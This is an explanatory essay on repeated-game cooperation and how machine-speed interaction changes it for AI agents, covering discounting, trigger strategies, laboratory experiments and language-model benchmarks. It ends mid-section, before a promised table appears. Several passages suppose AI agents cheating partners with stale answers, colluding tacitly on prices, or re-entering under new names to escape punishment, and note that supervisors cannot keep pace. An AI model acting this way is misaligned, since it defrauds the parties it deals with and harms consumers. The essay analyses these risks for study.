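# Machine-speed interaction and repeated-game cooperation among AI agents

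## Repeated cooperation and what machine speed changes

In game theory, a repeated game is a situation where the same parties face the same choice again and again and can react to what happened before. Repetition gives self-interested parties a reason to cooperate, because whoever cheats today can expect the other side to stop cooperating tomorrow. Economists and political scientists developed the idea for people, firms and states, which take days or months to act and respond. AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf, can act and respond in seconds, and the fastest trading programs do so in microseconds.

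Take two such agents. One works for a delivery company and computes route times. The other works for a retailer and computes forecasts of demand. They swap these services twenty times a minute, and each can either do the full computation for the other or save the cost by sending back a stale answer that looks much the same. Two firms that made this swap by hand, once a month, would face the same temptation. Will the agents cheat each other more than the firms would, or less? ("Cheat" here means only that a program selects the move that helps its own side at the other's expense. Nothing turns on whether it has intentions.)

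### One play and many

The standard model of this temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, usually get the credit for it. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. Each player can either cooperate (here, do the full computation) or defect (send the stale answer). In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the delivery company's agent and the second is the payoff to the retailer's.

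| | Retailer's agent cooperates | Retailer's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Delivery agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the retailer's agent cooperates, the delivery agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the retailer's agent defects, the delivery agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives the delivery agent a higher payoff either way, and because the table is symmetric, the same is true for the retailer's agent. In a single play, both defect and each gets 1, though both could have had 3. This argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs. For repeated play, theorists usually also require the payoff for mutual cooperation, here 3, to be at least the average of 5 and 0, since otherwise the two agents would do better by taking turns defecting.

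Now suppose the agents play this same game, called the stage game, repeatedly. Their choices depend on how much later rounds count. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round relative to the current one. It can represent impatience or the probability that there is a next round, and the mathematics is much the same either way. The influence of later rounds on the current choice is called the "shadow of the future", and it grows with δ.

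Suppose both agents follow a trigger strategy: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect forever. (This unforgiving version has the name "grim trigger".) An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that cheats now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

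A player who cheats gains 2 in the current round and loses 2 in every later round, so a 50% chance of meeting again after each round is just enough to deter cheating.

That result requires that nobody can foresee when the game will end. If both sides know which round is the last, they defect in it, since no punishment can follow. Then nothing they do in the round before can affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This holds however many rounds there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper and a customer who can work out that they will never make more than 10¹² transactions; on the strict logic, even that limit prevents cooperation today. In practice, people in long games of fixed length mostly cooperate until the last few rounds, which suggests that the argument assumes too much about how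 they reason. It requires each party to do the whole calculation and trust that the other has done it too, which is a poor description of people, though it may be a slightly better one of software.

Tit-for-tat is a milder and more famous rule than grim trigger. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and tit-for-tat scored highest. It won again in a second tournament, whose sixty-three entrants all had the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to the fact that it never defects first, retaliates, forgives, and is easy for other players to predict.

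With the payoffs above, tit-for-tat needs a somewhat higher δ than grim trigger does to sustain cooperation. A player who cheats once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again gains 2 in the first round but gets 0 instead of 3 in the next, so cheating is profitable unless δ is at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first then copies that, and they keep alternating between payoffs of 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5 each.

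Both rules are instances of a more general result called the folk theorem. It says that if players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain in equilibrium almost any average outcome possible in the stage game, as long as each player gets more than it could secure against the worst the others can do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Mutual cooperation can be sustained this way, but endless cheating is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Friedman and Oprea (2012) point out in *A Continuous Dilemma* that repeated play can support all-defect "just as easily". So even if fast interaction raises the effective δ, it widens the set of stable outcomes to include cooperation but doesn't determine which outcome the agents reach.

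Some evidence suggests that repetition alone does not ensure cooperation among AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which fifteen language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake, where restraint now preserves the stock for later. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource only 54% of the time. This is weak evidence about incentives, because the models are old by now and poor planning could cause a collapse as easily as selfishness.

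### Four clocks

To say that agents interact "at machine speed" is to run several things together. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, separated three of them: a lower interest rate (which works much like a longer expected relationship), a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter lag before accumulated information reaches the players. Under perfect monitoring, where players see each other's past moves exactly, the three changes are equivalent. Under imperfect monitoring, where players see only a noisy signal, they have different effects. For AI agents it makes sense to add a fourth, because a person usually stands somewhere behind the program. The four clocks are:

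- The action period, which is the time for which a player's choice stays fixed before the player can change it. For the two agents it is three seconds, and for the two firms a month.
- The reaction lag, which is the time between one player's change of behaviour and the other's response, including any delay in observing the change.
- The expected length of the relationship, counted in hours or years and not in rounds.
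- The time that a human supervisor needs to notice that something is wrong and intervene.

Speeding up one of these does not necessarily speed up the others. Suppose the agents still trade every three seconds, but the retailer can check the route times only against delivery records that arrive overnight. A delivery agent that starts sending stale answers just after one check can send 28,800 of them before the retailer's agent has any evidence to react to. It earns 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round. Cooperation then requires δ²⁸⁸⁰⁰ ≥ 1/2, or a per-round δ of at least 0.999976.

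This is equivalent to the earlier condition, though it looks much more demanding. The delivery agent must still put at least half as much weight on tomorrow morning as on the present. Trading three times as fast would triple the number of rounds in a day without changing that condition, whereas a faster check would help. If the retailer expects to switch to another supplier's agent by the evening, the next morning carries no weight, and the thousands of rounds in between don't deter defection.

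Much of the theory ignores this distinction because it assumes that agents learn of a defection immediately. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, Conitzer notes that this assumption is common and asks what happens when knowledge of a defection has to spread through a network. He describes experiments on random networks, from joint work with Catherine Moon, in which the outcome switched between complete cooperation and complete defection, with little in between. If real agents behave the same way, a modest change in how far ahead they look, or in how much they gain from cooperating, could switch a whole population from one to the other.

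Cooperation is still possible with delays, though. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extended the folk theorem to games in which information about the other players' moves arrives after a random lag. In its equilibria, players wait to respond until delayed information has probably arrived. This works for sufficiently patient players, and a long reaction lag increases the patience required.

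The action period can even shrink to zero while the reaction lag remains. In a game without rounds, where players may switch moves at any instant, Friedman and Oprea suggest that the most obvious way to model play is to specify a minimum reaction time. The lag then keeps cheating profitable, since a cheater earns the higher payoff until the other side responds.

### The supervisor's clock

Human review has barely sped up. A manager who checks on the two agents once an hour finds 1,200 finished exchanges. Approving each one in advance would slow the trade to human speed, so there is pressure to take the person out of the loop. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous agents to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop, and they note that groups of advanced AI agents already carry out tasks such as trading million-dollar assets.

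For one week, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran a classified-advertisement marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, with AI agents representing both buyers and sellers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes the experiment. NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling* reports that it took place in 2025 and that the agents listed the goods, negotiated and closed deals without human intervention. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* adds that Anthropic ran four versions at once. In one of them, participants exchanged the actual items, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. In a survey afterwards, 46% of participants said they would pay for a similar service.

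Project Deal is evidence that agents can and do deal with each other without a person approving each step. It provides little evidence about cheating, because the owners were colleagues and the stakes were low. A week of second-hand sales also offers few chances to punish a partner who misbehaved, since an agent that misleads a buyer's agent may never meet it again.

### Cooperation for whom

Cooperation gives the parties a better outcome than one-off self-interest would, but other people may lose by it. Two neighbouring petrol stations, for example, can face the same four payoffs as the two agents, and the same arithmetic of δ applies. For them, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting. If each station expects the other to match a price cut at once, neither cuts, and motorists pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion when it rests on expected retaliation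 rather than on an agreement.

Hammond and colleagues use this difference to classify failures among AI agents. If people want the agents to cooperate and they don't, the failure is miscoordination when the agents share a goal and conflict when their goals differ. If people want the agents to compete and they cooperate instead, the failure is collusion. Their historical example of collusion is pricing software in the German retail petrol market. So if speed helps agents cooperate, it would benefit the retailer and the delivery company but hurt anyone who buys from two fast sellers.

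### Deterrence or cascade

There are two conflicting claims about how speed affects cooperation. The first is that speed deters cheating, because a cheat profits only until the other side reacts. An agent gains almost nothing by cheating a partner that reacts within a second, and it has a lot to lose if it expects thousands more exchanges with that partner.

The second claim is that speed removes deliberation, the time and computation that an agent, or the person supervising it, spends weighing a choice before acting. A firm with a month before the next meeting can telephone and ask whether the bad forecast was a trick or a broken database. An agent that answers in three seconds will probably retaliate before asking. Its retaliation may provoke other agents, whose retaliation may provoke more. This is a cascade, in which a small disturbance grows because the agents are all reacting to one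 another. The usual example is the stock-market flash crash of May 2010. Hammond and colleagues warn that delegating to advanced agents could in some circumstances raise "both the speed and the scale" at which conflict emerges.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because both depend on fast retaliation. Such retaliation deters cheating but does damage when it follows an error, so its effect depends largely on how often errors occur and who can stop it. Suppose one in 10,000 exchanges is honest but looks like cheating, and both sides play grim trigger. Two firms that meet monthly can expect to go more than 800 years before a false alarm ends their cooperation. The two agents, at twenty exchanges a minute, can expect a false alarm in a little over eight hours, and the supervisor may well be asleep when it happens.

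## Why faster retaliation should make cooperation easier

Suppose for now that there are no false alarms and each agent immediately sees exactly what the other did. The case for speed is then fairly simple, and it predates AI agents by decades. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gives two ways to enlarge the shadow of the future: making a relationship last longer and making its meetings more frequent.

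### Axelrod's frequency argument

Retaliation deters only a player who gives enough weight to later moves, and the discount factor (δ) measures that weight. Axelrod shows this with the same payoffs that the delivery and retail agents face (5, 3, 1 and 0). Against a tit-for-tat player, when δ is 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 points and steady defection 14. When δ is 0.3, cooperation is worth 4.3 points and defection 5.4, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters defection.

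Speed matters because the discount factor compares one move with the next, however much calendar time separates them. Axelrod imagines players who value a payoff two years from now at half of what it would be worth today. If they move once every two years, δ is 0.5, which is too low for tit-for-tat with these payoffs. If they move once a month, δ rises to about 0.97 because less time passes between moves, even though the players are no more patient and their relationship lasts no longer. This assumes that impatience and the risk of a break-up both build up with calendar time. If every exchange carried its own fixed risk of ending the relationship, adding exchanges would not help.

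Parties can also meet more often without acting any faster. One way is to deal with fewer partners, as birds do when they hold a territory and so keep meeting the same few neighbours. Axelrod thinks this is one reason why cooperation comes more easily in small towns than in large cities. Another way is to break one large exchange into many small ones, so that cheating on any one gains little compared with what the cheater could still get from the rest. After the 1973 war, Henry Kissinger arranged for Israel to withdraw from the Sinai in stages, coordinated with Egyptian moves towards normal relations. Some businesses similarly ask for payment on a large order in phases. Splitting a deal takes people time and paperwork, but two programs can do it with almost no effort, so this may turn out to be one of the bigger advantages of machine speed.

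In a shorter version of the book, Axelrod adds a separate reason to respond quickly. He writes that he began the project believing one should be slow to anger, but the tournament results changed his mind. The longer a defection goes unanswered, the more likely the other player is to conclude that defecting is worthwhile, and the harder the habit is to break. This reason depends on what the other player learns, so it would hold even for players who don't discount the future. He applied this reasoning to arms control, where he thought an agreement could be stable only if each side could detect violations before they added up to a decisive advantage.

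### The condition for cooperation

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom formalize the perfect-monitoring case. Each player earns π per unit of time while both cooperate and nothing while both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns π + g, so g is the extra gain from cheating. Actions stay fixed for a period of length t. Players discount the future at a rate r per unit of time, which can include the rate at which relationships break up. The per-period discount factor is then δ = e^(−rt).

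Suppose both play grim trigger. Measured in multiples of one period's length, continued cooperation is worth π/(1 − δ). A cheat is worth π + g once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when

π/(1 − δ) ≥ π + g, which simplifies to δ ≥ g/(π + g).

Replacing δ with e^(−rt) and taking logarithms gives

rt ≤ ln(1 + π/g).

The right-hand side depends only on the payoffs. On the left, the discount rate and the action period appear only as a product, so under perfect monitoring, halving one has the same effect as halving the other. For example, two players who move every second can cooperate as easily as two players who are ten times as patient and move every ten seconds.

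The delivery and retail agents each get 1 from mutual defection, 3 from mutual cooperation, and 5 from cheating while the other cooperates. So π and g are both 2, and the condition is again δ ≥ 0.5, or rt ≤ 0.69. Suppose their relationship ends at random at a rate of one an hour, and they have no other reason to discount the future. Then δ is 0.37 if they move once an hour, which is too low for cooperation, and 0.997 if they move every ten seconds, which is easily high enough. Cooperation can last if they move at least once every 42 minutes or so, the period over which the relationship has an even chance of surviving.

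The last column, calculated from the same condition, gives the largest gain from cheating that still leaves cooperation stable at each speed. It is expressed as a multiple of the gain from cooperating and assumes that relationships end at a rate of one an hour.

| Action period | δ | Largest g/π |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 30 minutes | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| 10 minutes | 0.85 | 5.5 |
| 1 minute | 0.983 | 60 |
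| 10 seconds | 0.997 | 360 |
| 3 seconds | 0.9992 | 1,200 |

The two agents, whose g/π is 1, cross the threshold as the time between swaps falls from an hour to thirty minutes. Swapping faster still doesn't affect whether they can cooperate, though it would matter for a pair that faced a much larger temptation. The same condition also determines how long the two sides must expect their relationship to last. Two firms that make the swap monthly must expect about six weeks together, while two agents that make it every three seconds must expect a little over four seconds.

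Since mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every speed, the table shows only where cooperation is possible.

### When both sides know the end

The condition also assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. However short the rounds are, agents who know which one is last have no reason to cooperate in it, because no retaliation can follow. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

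The unravelling argument fails in continuous time because it has to start from a last move, and there isn't one. Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treat continuous time as "discrete time, but with a grid that is infinitely fine", so even a thousandth of a second before the end, infinitely many moments remain. They then keep only the equilibria that survive when players repeatedly discard weakly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. According to Friedman and Oprea, this leaves a single outcome in games similar to the prisoner's dilemma, which is full cooperation from start to finish.

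No computer plays in continuous time, since it always has some shortest interval between actions. But Simon and Stinchcombe also proved that for any perfect equilibrium of the continuous game (roughly, one in which every threat is credible), there is an approximate equilibrium close to it on any sufficiently fine time grid. In an approximate equilibrium, players can gain by changing their strategies, but only by less than some small amount ε. So in practice, cooperation up to a known end depends on whether the players pursue very small gains.

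Friedman and Oprea calculate how small these gains are by adapting a 1986 model by Radner. Each player cooperates until a planned cutoff time, and answers any earlier defection after a lag τ, measured as a fraction of the whole game. Over a full game, mutual cooperation earns each player 10 points, cheating a cooperator earns x, mutual defection earns y, and cooperating with a cheater earns 0. A player who never defects first loses at most (x + y − 10)τ compared with the best possible reply. With x = 18, y = 4 and a lag of one hundredth of the game, that is 0.12 points, compared with the 10 earned by cooperating throughout. A player who stops cooperating a fifth of the game before the partner planned to stop loses 1.14 points. Since neither player knows the other's cutoff, it seems sensible to wait. If the lag is an eighth of the game, however, a player who waits can lose as much as 1.5 points,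 and stopping early starts to look more attractive.

This explanation fits people well, because they usually ignore a gain as small as 0.12 points, but it is less reassuring about software. Cooperation would still unravel between two programs that each maximise their payoff exactly, know when the game ends, and know all this about each other, because they would act on any gain above zero. Making the lag a thousand times shorter would shrink the gain from cheating at the last moment but would not remove it. Leaving the end date open would do more to help such programs cooperate.

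Continuous-time theory doesn't predict a unique outcome either. Bergin and MacLeod (1993), whom Friedman and Oprea also discuss, model the move to continuous time differently. In their model, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least the payoff from mutual defection.

### From one move a minute to continuous play

Friedman and Oprea tested these predictions on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In the main sessions, pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and then changed partners at random, 32 times in all. They could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time, and the computer registered a switch in under 50 milliseconds. In other sessions, players made either one move per game or eight, and in the eight-move games they saw their partner's choice only at the end of each move. Game length and the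 money at stake were the same in all sessions, so the sessions differed only in how often a player could respond.

The experiment used four sets of payoffs. Restated in terms of π and g, these are the median shares of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, once they had played twelve practice-like early periods:

| π | g | One move | Eight moves | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0% | 75% | 93% |
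| 6 | 8 | 0% | 50% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| 2 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| All four together | | 0% | 25% | 89% |

Cooperation depended heavily on the payoffs in games with eight moves, but very little in continuous play. This is roughly what one would expect if the gain from cheating lasts so briefly that its size hardly matters.

In three further sessions, Friedman and Oprea kept the second set of payoffs and varied the number of moves per minute from 2 to 60. Their model predicted that, for these payoffs, the median share of time spent in mutual cooperation would be 1 − 4.24τ, where τ is one divided by the number of moves. This formula gives no cooperation at two or four moves, then 47% at eight, 72% at fifteen, 86% at thirty and 93% at sixty. The results followed it closely. Cooperation never got going at two or four moves, rose nearly in a straight line as the lag shrank, and came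 close to the level reached in continuous time at sixty moves. The formula rests on one class of approximate equilibria among many, which Friedman and Oprea chose because it fitted their first sessions, but the later sessions were still a fair test of it.

In continuous play, half of the pairs that started outside mutual cooperation reached it within about three seconds. Most pairs then cooperated until about the last three seconds, when one player defected and the other quickly followed. Earlier defections seldom lasted. When a player broke off cooperation with more than ten seconds left, that player returned to it first in 82% of cases, and in another 16% the partner offered to resume. The median response to a defection took 0.62 seconds. Fast reactions let players punish quickly, and they also made it less risky to offer cooperation, since a player whose offer got no answer could withdraw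 it almost at once. Grim trigger, the strategy in the derivation, never resumes cooperation after a defection, so these students were playing something more forgiving.

A few players tried "blitzing", Friedman and Oprea's term for defecting for an instant and returning to cooperation before the partner can react. One player did this once, earned a fraction of a penny, and then did it many times in a row until the partner retaliated. The blitzing stopped, but a similar episode followed later in the same minute.

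### Fixed and random endings

In ordinary repeated games, theory predicts more cooperation when the end is uncertain than when it is known. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) tests whether this still holds when players can react almost at once. The 240 participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, each played 23 games, every time with a new partner, and could change action every 0.16 seconds. Mutual cooperation paid each player 1 token a second, and mutual defection paid nothing. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 2 tokens a second, while the cooperator lost 2. These payoffs again make π equal to g.

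The experiment had four main versions, with 48 people in each. Games lasted exactly 60 seconds, exactly 20 seconds, or a random time that averaged about 60 or 20 seconds. Players in the random versions read instructions to imagine someone drawing a ball from a box at every tick, with a white ball ending the game. In the shorter random version, 8 balls in every 1,000 were white. The table shows the share of time players spent cooperating.

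| | Fixed end: mean (median) | Random end: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5% (84.0%) | 66.9% (84.8%) |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% (79.2%) | 52.3% (47.0%) |

In the long games the type of ending made no significant difference. In the short games people cooperated more when they knew exactly when the game would stop. Dal Bó found the reverse in 2005 with short games played in separate rounds, where a random end produced more cooperation.

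Cooperation broke down later as subjects gained experience. In the 60-second games with a fixed end, pairs that broke down for good did so on average 17.7 seconds before the end in their first six games and 7.1 seconds in their last five. In the 20-second games, the average fell from 7.4 seconds to 3.8. Bigoni and colleagues contrast this with experiments played in separate rounds, where practice usually teaches people to defect earlier. Their subjects also learned to respond to defections faster, but the delay in breakdown remained significant after controlling for reaction times.

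The simple condition can't explain why the short games with random endings went worst. If people take one second to react, an expected length of two seconds is enough to sustain cooperation, and these games averaged 20 seconds. Bigoni and colleagues think players had difficulty learning. Against a steady defector, a cooperator took about 1.6 seconds to stop cooperating, and some random games ended almost as soon as they began. Averaged over possible lengths, a steady defector earned 0.48 tokens a second from a conditional cooperator in the short random games, compared with 0.14 in the 20-second games with a fixed end. Both figures are well below the 1 token a second that two cooperators earned, but the noisier results in the random games made it harder for players to discover that defection earned less. In the last five games, about 15% of players in the short random version still used strategies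 of permanent defection, compared with 1% to 7% in the other three versions.

A fifth version gave players the same mixture of short and long games but announced each length in advance. Compared with the other versions, it indicated that unpredictability slowed the move towards cooperation more than variation in length did. The experiment tested only people, but a program that learns by trial and error might also be slower to cooperate when its games end early and without warning, even if δ in each game is high enough in theory to sustain cooperation.

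Human reaction times also kept both experiments from being fully continuous. *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, a later laboratory study, used new methods to remove this delay. It compared the two kinds of play in a simple timing game and found a very large gap between them, as the theory implies. A timing game is a different problem from the prisoner's dilemma, so this result supports the general theory of continuous games more than it supports any particular prediction about cooperation.

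### Four premises

The argument for speed holds only if the players see each other's actions exactly, react about equally fast, and are few. Their relationship must also last for a length of clock time that doesn't shrink as they speed up. The design of the prisoner's dilemma experiments met all these conditions. Two people sat at identical screens that showed every move, and their game ended after a fixed time or by a random draw at a fixed rate.

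Some real markets come close to exact observation because the relevant action is a public price. In the early 1990s, a computerised fare system let US airlines change their prices quickly and monitor their rivals'. The Department of Justice concluded that this helped keep fares high, at a cost to consumers of up to 2 billion dollars (recounted by Friedman and Oprea). The quality of a demand forecast is much harder to observe than a fare. Axelrod gives the example of nuclear test bans, which stalled for years because observers could not reliably tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012) emphasise in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* that faster reactions can even make cooperation harder when the evidence is noisy.

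Equal speed matters because each player is deterred by the other's reaction time. Suppose again that relationships end at a rate of one an hour. The delivery company uses an agent that can respond to cheating in ten seconds, while the retailer relies on a clerk who checks the results once an hour. The agent's fast retaliation deters the clerk from cheating, but the clerk's retaliation is an hour away and carries a weight of only 0.37, which is too little to deter the agent. A clerk who foresees this has no reason to cooperate either, so the slower reaction time determines whether both sides cooperate. Buying a faster agent deters the partner from cheating but doesn't reduce the buyer's own temptation to cheat. It also makes blitzing easier, though the partner can still punish a blitz after noticing it.

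Having many players can cancel out the gain from speed entirely. If an agent makes an exchange every three seconds but picks each partner at random from a pool of 1,200, it meets any given partner about once an hour. Its retaliation is then about as slow as if it moved hourly, unless partners tell one another who cheated. There is also some evidence that continuous time helps cooperation less in groups than in pairs. Bigoni and colleagues cite a four-person experiment by Charness and others (2011), in which players contributed to a shared fund and continuous play had a somewhat smaller effect on cooperation. Huberman and Glance (1993), in a model Friedman and Oprea describe, found that cooperation among many neighbouring players disappeared once they moved asynchronously. They warned that models in which everyone moves simultaneously can make cooperation look easier than it is.

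The premise about clock time may be the hardest one for AI agents to satisfy. Suppose the retailer needs about a hundred forecasts before its project is finished. At one a month by hand, that takes more than eight years, while the two agents finish in five minutes. The chance that any given exchange is followed by another is about 99% in both cases, so the extra speed does not make cooperation easier. And if software makes finding a new supplier as quick as trading with the old one, r will rise as t falls. The product rt could then stay the same or even rise.

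## Whether speed lengthens the relationship between AI agents

A job such as the retailer's hundred forecasts ends after a certain number of exchanges, however long they take. Most relationships can also end on any given day, regardless of how many exchanges take place that day, for example if the retailer goes bankrupt or changes supplier. Faster exchanges make such an event less likely between one exchange and the next, but they don't change the chance that the next exchange completes the job.

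### Clock time and number of rounds

Suppose relationships end by the clock at a rate r, the action period is t, and each exchange has a chance q of being the last one the job needs. The discount factor is then

δ = (1 − q)e^(−rt).

As t shrinks, the exponential term approaches 1 and δ approaches its upper limit, 1 − q. The table shows the largest temptation that cooperation can withstand under grim trigger, again as a multiple of the gain from cooperating (g/π). Relationships end at a rate of one per hour of clock time. In the last column, each exchange also has a 10% chance of completing the job, so an uninterrupted job takes ten exchanges on average.

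| Action period | Ends by the clock only | Ends by the clock or with the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 minutes | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 7.7 |
| 10 seconds | 360 | 8.8 |
| 3 seconds | 1,200 | 8.9 |

If only elapsed time can end the relationship, going from one exchange a minute to twenty lets cooperation withstand a temptation twenty times as large. If finishing a job can also end it, the same change raises the largest temptation that cooperation can withstand from 7.7 to 8.9, and no speed can raise it past 9. For a job that averages two exchanges, the limit is 1, which is only just enough for the delivery and retail agents.

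Cooperation is harder to sustain in a job that needs exactly ten messages, because both sides know which message is the last. Friedman and Oprea argue that players can cooperate up to a known end in a continuous game because the final stretch is a tiny share of the whole, whereas the last of ten messages is a tenth of the job however fast the messages are sent. Splitting the job into more messages would help, but the gain would come from the splitting, not the speed.

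Jobs also recur. Suppose the retailer orders ten forecasts every Monday. The agents finish in thirty seconds, then have nothing to trade for a week. Giving a stale answer in the tenth exchange gains the supplier 2 points but risks all later batches, each worth 20 points more with cooperation than without. If w is the chance that the same pair trades again the following Monday, honesty in the tenth exchange is the better choice when 20w/(1 − w) ≥ 2, so a chance of about 9% is enough. The agents' speed doesn't affect this condition. The supplier has reason to be honest in the last forecast because the retailer tends to come back with a lot of business.

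### Memory, replacement and new names

That calculation assumes that the retailer's agent remembers what happened the previous Monday. A large language model works from the text in its limited context window, so a new session starts with no record of earlier ones unless other software saves one and supplies it. If the retailer's agent forgets everything between sessions, the delivery agent effectively deals with a stranger each week, and its partner's memory no longer deters it.

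This kind of memory is also limited by the amount of text rather than by elapsed time. If a context window holds 2,000 exchanges, two agents that trade hourly can look back about twelve weeks, while two that trade every three seconds can look back 100 minutes.

Cooperation can survive a short memory, because each round of punishment leaves fresh evidence that something went wrong. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed players only the last three rounds and proved that this was enough, in theory, to sustain cooperation in their games. They tested six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas (games where each player gains by free-riding but all lose if everyone does). The models captured 7% of the possible gain from cooperation when they played once, and 59% when they played the same partner repeatedly with an 80%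 chance of another round.

Providers also replace their models, usually after months. At three seconds each, about 2.6 million exchanges fit into ninety days, so replacement hardly lowers δ for fast agents. But the successor may play differently even if it inherits the full record. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which models from different companies played each other. In one tournament, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63% of the time after a round in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A partner that had learned how much it could defect against one of these models without retaliation would have to learn again after a switch, and might do so only after the new model retaliated.

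New identities are probably the most serious problem, because the cheater controls them. Suppose a delivery agent can cheat, drop its name and return under a new one at a cost of c, and its partners trust newcomers. It then earns 5 − c in every round, instead of the 3 it would earn by cooperating, so punishment deters it only if a new name costs at least 2. A person needs days or weeks to set up a new company, but a program may be able to open a new account in less than a second, for almost nothing.

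Partners can defend themselves by penalizing newcomers. If the retailer's agent sends every newcomer a stale answer in the first exchange, a cheater that returns under a new name gains 2 from the cheat and then loses 3. This deters cheating when δ is at least 2/3. However, honest newcomers also lose 3, and the retailer's agent earns 5 from each of them, so it too has a reason to keep changing partners.

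Language models may not be wary enough of strangers. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a version in which partners changed every round and each player saw its new partner's record. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. If that held in a real market, an agent would get more cooperation with no record than with a good one. But players in this experiment lacked a record only in the first round, so the models may just have been more generous at the start.

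Changing partners also greatly reduced cooperation overall. Players achieved 59% of the possible gain with a fixed partner and 32% with changing partners. The share was 23% when they could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, so the extra information seems, if anything, to have reduced cooperation further.

Not all models react to a change of partner in this way. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. Among the language models, Gemma's cooperation fell the most, from 93% to 88%. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners (50%) than with fixed ones (28%). Models that cooperate with anyone don't need the prospect of future rounds to do so, but because they don't respond to that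 prospect either, a partner that notices this can exploit them indefinitely.

### Whose future counts

The threat of later punishment can deter a program that shuts down after one order only if the program acts in the interest of someone who will still be there, such as the company that runs it, and the punishment falls on that party. If a retailer can close a delivery company's account, and the delivery agent acts in the company's interest, what matters is how long the company expects to keep trading. If the agent maximises profit on the current order alone, it has no reason to be honest in the last exchange, even if the company expects to trade for another fifty years.

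Some evidence suggests that the agents' instructions determine this. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Gemini Pro play two repeated games. Agents told to maximise only their current-round payoff and ignore later rounds settled into the outcome that self-interest would produce in a one-off game. Agents told to maximise their total payoff over all rounds changed their play slowly and cautiously. When the instructions left out the number of rounds, play was unstable, as if the agents were switching at random between the two approaches.

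Suppose the delivery company runs 500 copies of its agent, all trading with the same retailer, and the retailer stops cooperating with all 500 if any one of them cheats. A copy that cheats alone gains 2 points but loses the company 1,000 in every later round, so a δ of 0.002 is enough to deter it. If the company has all 500 cheat in the same round, it gains 1,000 and loses 1,000 in every later round, and the required δ is back at 0.5. Collective punishment therefore works well against a single stray copy but adds no deterrence when the company has all its copies cheat together. Copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to respond to the same situation in the same way, so their cheating may be closer to the second case even without a decision by the company.

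It is harder to say whether a model would give up gains now to benefit its successors. Payne and Alloui-Cros instructed each model to maximise its total score, and Tewolde and colleagues gave similar instructions, so neither study covered what happens after the game ends.

### How language models respond to a random end

Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the expected length of matches across tournaments. All the tournaments used the payoffs that the delivery and retail agents faced (5, 3, 1 and 0). In the main runs, each tournament began with 24 players: two copies of each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and two copies each of a Google model and an OpenAI model. Every player played every other, strategies that scored above average multiplied, and this repeated for five phases. Depending on the tournament, each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after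 each round. The prompt stated this chance, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds. The table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated.

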